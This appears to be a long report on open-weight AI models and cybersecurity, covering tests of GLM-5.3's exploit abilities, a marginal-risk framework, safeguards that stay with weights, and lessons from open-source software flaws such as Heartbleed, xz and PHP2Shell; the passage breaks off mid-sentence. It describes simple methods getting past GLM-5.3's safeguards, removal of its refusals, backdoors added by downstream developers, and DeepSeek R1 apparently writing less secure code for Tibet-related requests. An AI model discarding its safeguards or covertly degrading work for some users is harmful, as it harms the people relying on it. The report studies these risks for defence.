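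Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, the researchers counted only complete attacks and gave each attempt equal weight. In a second test, the models had to take full control of programs from open-source projects, and two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, scored zero.

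| Tester | Test and scoring | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, best of three attempts, partial credit | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, as the company reported it | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
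| Anthropic | Full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Z.ai's figures come from Baptista and Chen's reporting on the launch. The same model's ExploitBench scores range from 12% to 61%, so a headline that quotes one score without the scoring method is almost meaningless.

The two outside assessments of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August, are broadly consistent. Anthropic found it nearly equal to a model Anthropic had announced in April, with differences small enough to be chance. CAISI compared it with the best models available and found it about four months behind, which matches the gap between the two announcements.

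One Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maker. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

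The largest difference between the companies' models was in their safeguards. In Anthropic's simulations, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and none worked against the Claude models that Anthropic protects. Anthropic's team also removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars without making it worse at science questions. Some of these methods need more access than any API customer has, so part of the difference comes from the decision to release the weights rather than from the quality of the safety training.

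Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk reasonably concludes that this can be true even though Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening the safeguards, because whatever Z.ai added turned out to be removable.

Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on longer operations. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting scenarios completed at least once is a suitable measure of the threat from an attacker who can keep trying, but it gives little indication of how often an attempt would succeed.

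### Attacks built from published repairs

All these tests took place in isolated environments against targets set up for them. Epoch AI, a research group, tried something closer to a real attack. A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls this interval the "patch gap" and describes GLM-5.3's ability to exploit it.

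The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker with little money who attacks each new version of the Firefox browser using only information available on the day of its release. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version. It broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each time, it built a web page that sent the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page, without the visitor having to click on anything else.

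Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, according to Epoch's full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). But the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack, though perhaps not for the second.

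To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model needed a flaw that nobody had made public, as well as the published fixes. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which repaired it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed.

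The researchers used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, and none of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say that a real attacker's actions would have looked the same. Hosting services may therefore detect far less than the 50% that the formula assumed. Their logs might still help the police, but only after an attack.

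Stricter filters would also block more defenders, a problem Hugging Face had in July. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the patch gap instead. Software makers can keep a fix private until the update is ready and deliver updates to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow because the model needed less than two days. This defence works even if nobody detects the attacker, whichever model the attacker uses.

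### Whether the predicted harm arrived

In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and has helped build Ai2's, argued that warnings about such models had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's own weights had become public in April. He thought attacks would have increased faster, but without a sudden jump.

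A run of critical security flaws followed, which people began to call "Black October". It included PHP2Shell, a flaw in software that runs much of the web. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and admitted that "fine" had been a poor word for an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

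Lambert also collected earlier predictions of harm. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Two months without a disaster are some evidence against Wiblin's prediction, but hardly any against Anthropic's, which was conditional and gave no date.

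Epoch's Firefox attack is one reason Lambert is relatively calm. An attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the web page and then profit from their files, and could fail or get caught at each step.

Black October is weak evidence for either side of the debate over open weights. Much of the activity came from defenders hurrying to repair flaws, and the discovery of a flaw doesn't show that anyone exploited it. Security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), so open weights don't explain that discovery. The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is only limited reassurance. When criminals run a model privately, victims usually can't tell which model they used, so publishing weights removes much of the evidence that would show whether publishing them was harmful.

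Most of the people in this dispute have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, points out that Anthropic's assessment ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, and says this could be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI would also lose customers to such models.

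Supporters of open models have equally clear interests. Z.ai wants developers to adopt its model, and its warning that GLM-5.3 was too capable to release immediately also advertised it. Hugging Face distributes open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, a claim that a critic quoted by The Next Web calls overstated. Lambert's work also depends on open models. CAISI and Epoch don't sell competing models, which is a reason to give their measurements more weight, although CAISI is part of a government competing with China over AI.

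### Marginal risk

The dispute is partly about what to compare a release with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the right question is how much harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They called this the marginal risk, and proposed six steps for assessing it:

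1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, can differ from one harm to another. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) rated it low for automated discovery of software flaws, because existing tools were already good and defenders could use the same models. It rated the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators made these much easier to produce and victims had few defences.

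A common mistake under this framework is to show only that an open model can help with something harmful. If a web search gives the same help, the release changes little. But evidence from 2026 makes the low estimate for hacking hard to maintain. Ament and colleagues note that exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to the best models. GLM-5.3 did it for about $1,000 per version. This is evidence for the fourth step, although it comes from an experiment rather than a count of victims.

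How far open models lag also matters, and estimates vary with the test. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.3 is the shortest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for the same model using Epoch's index of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

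GLM-5.3 gave ordinary criminals more than they already had. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview since April, but only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The baseline in the second step should therefore be what attackers can obtain, and by that measure GLM-5.3 added more than its rank among all models suggests. Restricting Mythos Preview also strengthened existing defences, the third step, because it gave defenders several months to repair software before a comparable model became public.

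Assessments of marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose each of five releases makes attackers 10% more successful than the one before. Each increase may look small, but together they raise attackers' success by 61%. A regulator could avoid this by also measuring each release's added risk against a fixed earlier date, or against the level of defence that software makers have reached.

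Delaying bad actors' access to dangerous models can be worthwhile even if they eventually get them, because a few months is valuable if defenders use the time. Some people think detecting misuse will soon be irrelevant. A commentary on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. Better security is sensible in any case. The commentary also says readers should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desk at home, but GLM-5.3 still needs data-centre hardware.

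### Protections that stay with the weights

If users can remove filters and refusals, developers can still try to build protection into the model so deeply that it is too hard to undo. Casper and colleagues survey this work and list 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups. They do not expect any of it to protect perfectly. Someone with enough data and computing power can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so the aim is to make this burdensome.

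| Approach | Aim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start | Promising for biological threats, doubtful for hacking |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Make dangerous abilities hard to add or restore | Current defences give way quickly |
| Tests on modified models | Find out before release what a model could do in the wrong hands | Feasible, and among AISI's two top priorities |
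| Staged deployment | Watch how early users behave before publishing the weights | Useful only until the weights are public |
| Provenance and forensics | Identify models and trace how people use and modify them | Helpful, but people can evade it |

Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. This helps because teaching a model knowledge it never had is harder than undoing training that makes it withhold knowledge. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without much loss of performance. A survey by Casper and colleagues reports that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien, who led the filtering study, is also an author of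 the survey, and several other authors work at AISI, so the survey's favourable assessment is not independent. However, other teams have also reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way.

Data filtering has not always worked, and one team that tried a form of it with OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues say it is hard to tell why results differ, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. They also found that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. A model can learn these tendencies from very little material.

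Filtering training data is particularly difficult for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that knows nothing about how attacks work will be poor at preventing them. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with this difficulty, since removing material on cyberattacks only slightly reduced the model's skill at exploiting real flaws. Filtering also becomes harder across many languages, and researchers don't yet know how often a model can work out dangerous things from harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until an expensive training run has finished.

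Tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a finished model resist later changes or forget what it learned, has a worse record so far. AISI says people can undo current versions in minutes. Casper and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the way models store knowledge, which is hard to remove once learned.

These shortcomings make testing before release more important. Asking the finished model harmful questions only shows a developer how it behaves with its safeguards intact. AISI recommends that auditors get full access and also measure what the model can do after someone deliberately modifies it for harm, since criminals will use that version. Z.ai spent its two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted partners. Because nobody can reverse a release of weights, the modified model's performance would be the result to publish.

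### What public weights let outsiders find

Public weights also make a model easier to examine. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch could all choose their own tests of GLM-5.3, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation and accepted OpenAI's limits. In separate tests, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which a company would want to know before giving the model control of its software. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as another example, because its release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

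Outsiders can also find biases that ordinary users would be unlikely to notice. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had asked R1 to write programs, running its own copy of the model to avoid the filters on DeepSeek's service. The code had serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words. When CrowdStrike added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. A customer who received one flawed program would have taken it for an ordinary mistake. The researchers found the pattern only because they could repeat the request many times with small changes.

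Researchers who have a model's weights can keep the model unchanged, let others repeat their experiments on an identical copy, and examine the calculations it performs before it answers. Customers of a closed model can also question it repeatedly, but they cannot prevent the provider from changing it or test it without the provider's filters.

Still, CrowdStrike could only offer theories about the cause. DeepSeek might have trained the model to treat certain subjects differently, or the effect might be an accident of training. This distinction matters for detecting operator misuse, since the same flawed code could be evidence of sabotage or of carelessness. Goodfire could go further in explaining Olmo's behavior because it had the training data.

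Even people who have the weights will probably miss some hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many developers, any of whom could add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass thousands of tests if none of them contains the trigger. A company that downloads a modified model from a stranger is therefore trusting everyone who has altered it, and may not know who they are.

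## Does publishing source code get flaws and abuse found?

Programmers have argued since the 1990s over whether publishing source code makes software safer. They have far more experience than AI developers of letting strangers inspect a system. Only some of that experience applies to AI, partly because nobody can spot a backdoor in a model by reading its weights, as a programmer might by reading source code.

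### Many readers, some of them hostile

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) compared two ways of writing software. In the cathedral style, a small group works in private between releases. In the bazaar style, which Raymond took from the operating system Linux, anyone can read the code and send in changes, and new versions appear constantly. Raymond tried the bazaar style on an email program called fetchmail and argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

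The slogan became a standard argument that open software is more secure, but Raymond's longer version is mainly about problems that users run into. He argued that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. Users complain when an email program loses their messages, but a security flaw usually causes them no trouble until an attacker uses it, so somebody has to go looking for it.

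Attackers can read published code too. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its source code in 2026 after five years. Pumfleet's *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* gives security in the age of AI as the only reason. It's FOSS, a news site about free software, replied that this treats AI purely as a tool for attackers. It added that Cal.com had already rewritten its login and data-handling code without making the same changes to the public version. Published code is evidence about an operator's conduct only if the operator runs it, and anyone who checked Cal.com's public code after the rewrite was checking a different program from the one that held customers' data.

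### Why the two effects can cancel

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, found a way to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. In his paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he treats an attacker as another tester who keeps the results secret.

In a hypothetical program with a great many flaws, each flaw has its own rate r, the chance that an hour of random testing triggers it. If testers fix every flaw they trigger, a given flaw survives t hours of testing with probability e<sup>−rt</sup>, and adds r × e<sup>−rt</sup> on average to the program's remaining failure rate. A flaw that appears every ten minutes is soon fixed, while one that appears once in a million years probably remains but hardly ever causes a failure. Most failures after t hours therefore come from flaws with rates near 1/t.

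In a large program, rare flaws outnumber common ones. If the density of flaws at rate r is K/r, adding up their contributions gives

E = ∫ r × (K/r) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dr = K/t.

Here E is the chance of a failure per hour, and K depends on how good the code was at the start. Anderson shows that this holds approximately over a wide range of t, so twice as much testing roughly halves the failure rate.

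Now suppose each hour of searching without the source code achieves only 1/λ as much. The testers' t hours then count as only t/λ hours, so the failure rate for someone who can read the code rises to λK/t. But attackers can't read it either, and their search is also λ times slower, so the failure rate for them is still K/t. The table shows the results for K = 1, λ = 7 and 10,000 hours of testing.

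| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Equivalent hours with the source code | 10,000 | 1,429 |
| Hours an attacker with the code would need to find a flaw | 10,000 | 1,429 |
| Hours a real attacker needs | 10,000 | 7 × 1,429 = 10,000 |

The closed program contains more flaws, but each is harder to find, and the attacker needs the same time either way.

If publication makes testers a times faster and attackers b times faster, the same algebra gives attackers a success rate of (b/a) × K/t. When few well-meaning people read the code, a might be only 2 while b is 7, and the 10,000 hours an attacker needs would fall to 2,857. If a were 7 and b were 2, the time would rise to 35,000 hours.

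A closed vendor can try to get the benefits of both approaches by letting only its own staff read the code. Suppose the staff test for 100,000 hours and λ is 100. Attackers then need 10 million hours to find a flaw, compared with 100,000 if the vendor had published the code. Anderson expected this advantage to fade once customers started testing too. After 25 million hours of outside testing, attackers would need 35 million hours with the code closed and about 25 million with it open, so the advantage would shrink from a factor of 100 to 1.4.

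The title of Anderson (2005), *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, limits the equivalence to an ideal world. Some readers still took the result as a claim that open systems are never better than closed ones.

### What upsets the balance

In the formula, t counts only the hours people actually spend testing, and publishing code doesn't oblige anyone to read it. Anderson observes that volunteers mostly fix failures that irritate them, while a hostile government can pay a team to study one obscure component for months. Users may also leave the work to one another, so an open program with a million users but only two regular readers has a small t.

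The formula also assumes that testers remove each flaw as soon as they find it. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframes only after customers had reported them eight times, and recalls a vendor that spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. Even when a vendor fixes a flaw promptly, users remain exposed until they install the fix.

Very rare flaws favour the attacker, who needs only one. Anderson's extreme case is a program with a million flaws, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, with only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's is among them. Testing barely lowers the failure rate of such a program, so the effects of closing the code on attacker and defender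 don't cancel out. If closing it slowed everyone down sevenfold, the attacker would need 7,000 hours and the defender would lose almost nothing, so secrecy does help in this case.

### Three flaws in public code

| | Heartbleed | xz Utils | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in released code | Two years, from March 2012 | Five weeks, from February 2024 | Over 14 years in the oldest affected version |
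| Who found it | A Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon | A Microsoft engineer | The security firms Calif and Wiz, and OpenAI |
| How | Line-by-line reading; work on a testing tool | Investigating slow logins | AI-assisted audits |
| Known harm | Stolen data, including about 900 Canadians' social insurance numbers | None | At least 25 servers taken over; many websites offline |

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

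Any competent reader could have noticed the missing check. Neel Mehta at Google found it in 2014 by reading the code line by line, and Codenomicon found it independently within days. At the time, OpenSSL had about one full-time developer and received roughly $2,000 a year in donations. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found no sign of attacks in stored network traffic from before the announcement, but attacks began within a day of it. Attackers and defenders therefore both seem to have missed the flaw for two years, which is consistent with Anderson's model but does not fit Raymond's slogan well.

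The xz Utils backdoor was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful changes to a small compression program found in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 this person released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. The harmful code was in compressed test files, which people do not read. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed the backdoor.

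Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had got beyond early versions of a few Linux systems. He noticed the problem partly by luck, not by reading the code, but access to the code let him find the cause as an outsider, without asking anyone. With a closed program, he could have complained about slow logins but might have had to wait for the vendor to investigate. In this case, that would have meant relying on Jia Tan, the maintainer who had planted the backdoor. The project's openness to new maintainers had also let Jia Tan in, but that risk doesn't count against publication itself, because a developer can publish code without accepting changes from strangers.

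### PHP2Shell

PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the first arose when a request ran out of its permitted memory at a particular moment, after which PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the flaws affected every version from 5.4.0, which was released in 2012.

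People had come close to the memory flaw several times. Calif's *php2shell* traces the idea to an attack that Stefan Esser found in 2004, and mentions a harmless-looking report of a related flaw in 2020. In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the auditors found 27 problems even though they checked only the most critical code. Calif writes that the auditors rediscovered the memory flaw, but the PHP Foundation credits one of its contracted developers, who was fixing another problem the auditors had reported.

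On either account, insiders knew of the danger two years before the flaw was fixed. No one had yet shown how to exploit it, and every proposed fix would have broken something, such as the many extensions other programmers had written. The security team needed consensus but could not reach it. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" caused by the decision process and a lack of resources. More readers could have helped by proving earlier that the flaw was exploitable, but the team would still have had to agree on a fix.

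Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Calif had expected to find nothing critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI, and the Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif says the breakthrough came from asking questions based on Esser's work from 2004. AI did a great deal of reading, but someone who remembered that work had to direct it.

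Early reports found many attempted attacks but few successes. On 22 October, Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reported millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 attacking addresses in five days and reported that no public attack method yet worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts on the company's decoy servers and two successes.

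But a more skilled attacker had already succeeded elsewhere. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an operation that the security firm Dream observed on 25 October and attributes to a suspected China-linked group. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, obtained version details from 5,000, selected 240 targets and took complete control of 25 servers, three of which belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. The attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on their machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. These tools suggest that the attackers used both closed and open-weight models, but don't show which model, if any, wrote the attack.

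PHP updated four branches on 21 October, but the firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, which belongs to none of them. The flaw was in open code, so programmers could adapt the fix for older versions, but a firewall's owner normally has to wait for the manufacturer to do so.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. That can't be judged from the low recorded harm, because the reaction helped keep it low. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, which kept attackers out but was itself disruptive. The repairs also did not permanently prevent this kind of attack. In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw.

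### Comparisons of open and closed software

Three famous cases are a poor sample because people remember alarming flaws. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used packages, including rivals such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. The open and closed packages did not differ significantly in the severity of their flaws. How well a supplier fixed them depended on its policy rather than on whether it published its code.

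This is roughly what Anderson's symmetry predicts, but other work by Schryen on the same packages fits the K/t formula less well. In 14 of the 17, the total number of published flaws climbed steadily over time. Under the formula, the climb should slow, because each doubling of the testing time turns up only about as many new flaws as the previous one. The climb probably stayed steady because developers kept adding code, and flaws with it. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, removed this effect by following only the original code of OpenBSD, an open operating system with a reputation for careful auditing. Discovery slowed in that code, but people took more than two and a half years to report half of the old flaws they eventually found.

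Open projects also differ greatly in how long their flaws last. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that a flaw in open software goes unfixed for about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and seven for OpenSSL. Both programs' source code is public, so publication can't explain the gap. Google's paid security staff and its rewards for outsiders who report flaws probably explain some of it.

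Counts of published flaws may make closed software look better than it is, and this bias is hard to remove from comparisons with open software. A closed vendor can find a flaw internally, fix it in the next update and never mention it, whereas an open project's changes are public.

### Keeping a flaw secret inside an open project

Fully open projects still keep some information secret. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who prepare a fix and publish it together with a warning. The code stays public throughout, but at first only a small group knows about the flaw, and the maintainers widen that group in steps.

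The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to answer a report of a flaw quickly, move the discussion and the draft fix to one private place, and agree on a timetable with the person who reported it. The process has no automatic deadline, so it depends on people keeping to the agreement.

| 2026 | What happened to PHP2Shell | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI reported a working attack | The finders and PHP's security staff |
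| Before the release | The largest web hosts received repairs | A wider group that had promised secrecy |
| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempted attack | Probably at least one outsider |
| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked | The public knew that something was wrong |
| 21 October | PHP published the repairs | Anyone who compared the old and new code |

The secret mostly held for ten weeks. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits it with preventing a wave of break-ins, since the companies that host the most websites could protect them before most attackers knew where to look. The flaws were also hard to exploit, so secrecy was only part of the reason. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports the attempt that Amazon recorded four days before the repair. Whittaker suggests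 that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. This kind of secrecy doesn't protect against attackers who find the flaws independently.

People told about a flaw in advance can also release the repair before the agreed date. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, did this. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified shipping the repairs early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) found those reports unconvincing. An early release protects one company's customers, but attackers can study the repair to learn how to exploit the flaw against everyone else. If attacks have begun, it is better for the maintainers to bring the date forward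 for everyone.

Secrecy also reduces the pressure to fix flaws. Anderson noted growing support for publishing flaws after a fixed notice period, because without that threat vendors may do little. PHP's two-year delay supports this, because hardly anyone outside the project could ask why the repair was taking so long. A fixed date might have forced the security team to choose an imperfect fix in 2024. It might also have alerted attackers to a flaw that no one then knew how to exploit, so the case for a deadline is much stronger once somebody has a working attack.

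### When AI does the reading

AI makes it easier to read code that people have neglected. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly catalogued flaws for the year, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the 2026 flaws, about 0.5%, so the rise does not come from one company's restricted model. The totals combine open and closed software, so we can't tell from them which had the larger increase.

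VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws and that this share has remained stable. At that rate, as the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number exploited rises from about 670 to about 1,400. If the thousands of flaws AI added were all trivial, the share should have fallen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI was changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's estimate that exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

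The balance had looked more favourable to defenders in July, when *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Both can be true, since attackers need only a few useful flaws out of the 100,000.

If attackers and defenders use the same AI tools, Anderson's formula suggests that AI need not favour open or closed software in the long run. But attackers can already study the compiled version of a closed program with some effort. If AI makes this easier, λ falls and the head start from private testing shrinks, which weakens one reason for closing code. Cal.com may therefore gain less from secrecy than it hopes.

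Fixing flaws has not become easier at the same rate as finding them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes each decision and works on each repair. The PHP2Shell repair took 71 days from the first working attack. Once a repair is public, users may have very little time to install it. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox updates into attacks in under two days. An open project with many AI systems reading its code but too few maintainers can learn of more flaws without becoming better protected.

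### What carries over to AI models

The lessons apply most directly to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that trains it, runs it and filters its answers. People can read this code, report a flaw and send everyone the fix. Publishing it doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it, so a developer that wants scrutiny may have to pay for it, as the Sovereign Tech Agency did for PHP's audit in 2024.

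Weights are more like the test files in xz, which were public but which nobody could usefully read. Outsiders can run a model and notice odd behaviour, much as Freund noticed the slow logins, but they can't trace it to a faulty line. Access to the training data makes some tracing possible, and Goodfire used it to trace Olmo's fault. With ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild the program from its source and check whether the result matches the version people download. The same check on a large model would mean repeating the whole training run, and small differences between computers might still produce different weights.

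Repairs also work differently for downloaded weights. A software update protects people because those at risk from the flaw are the ones who install it. The website's owner wants the new version of PHP, and the attacker can't stop them from installing it. But a criminal who uses downloaded weights to plan a fraud has no reason to replace them with a safer version, and the victims can't update the criminal's copy. Anderson's t keeps growing for each new release, but an attacker can go back to an old one and search it for as long as they like.

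However, some flaws in a model endanger the people who run it. For example, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet. The harm fell on those who used the code, and they would gladly switch to a corrected model. For flaws like this, publishing weights can bring much the same benefit as publishing source code, provided somebody tests the model, the developer retrains it, and users hear about the new version.

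For the same reason, coordinated disclosure only partly works for open-weight models. A researcher who finds a way past a closed model's safeguards can tell the developer privately, and the developer can fix the model for every user before the method becomes public. With open weights, keeping the method secret only gives the developer time to improve the next release and hosting services time to add filters.

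## What did partial disclosure by social media platforms reveal?

Social media companies keep most of their workings secret, but millions of people see the results. Each time somebody opens X, formerly Twitter, a ranking system picks a few posts out of millions. Users have long suspected the company of boosting some people and quietly hiding others, which would be operator misuse. The platforms also face user misuse, such as propaganda spread through fake accounts. X has published parts of its ranking code since 2023, and European law requires the largest platforms to give researchers some of their data. Outsiders have therefore had time to learn how much they can check with access to only part of a system.

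### What X published and what it kept back

Twitter published the code of its recommendation system on 31 March 2023. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the code doesn't directly specify how to rank tweets. Models learn this from records of what users liked and shared, and Twitter withheld both the models and the records to protect users' privacy. Outsiders could read how the company trained its models, but they couldn't run those models to see why a tweet reached a particular person or whether the system favoured one kind of politics.

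The most informative part was a formula, which Twitter had to publish separately because it stores the numbers outside the code. For each tweet, the models predict the probability p that a user will take a particular action, such as liking, replying or reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a coefficient c and adds up the results:

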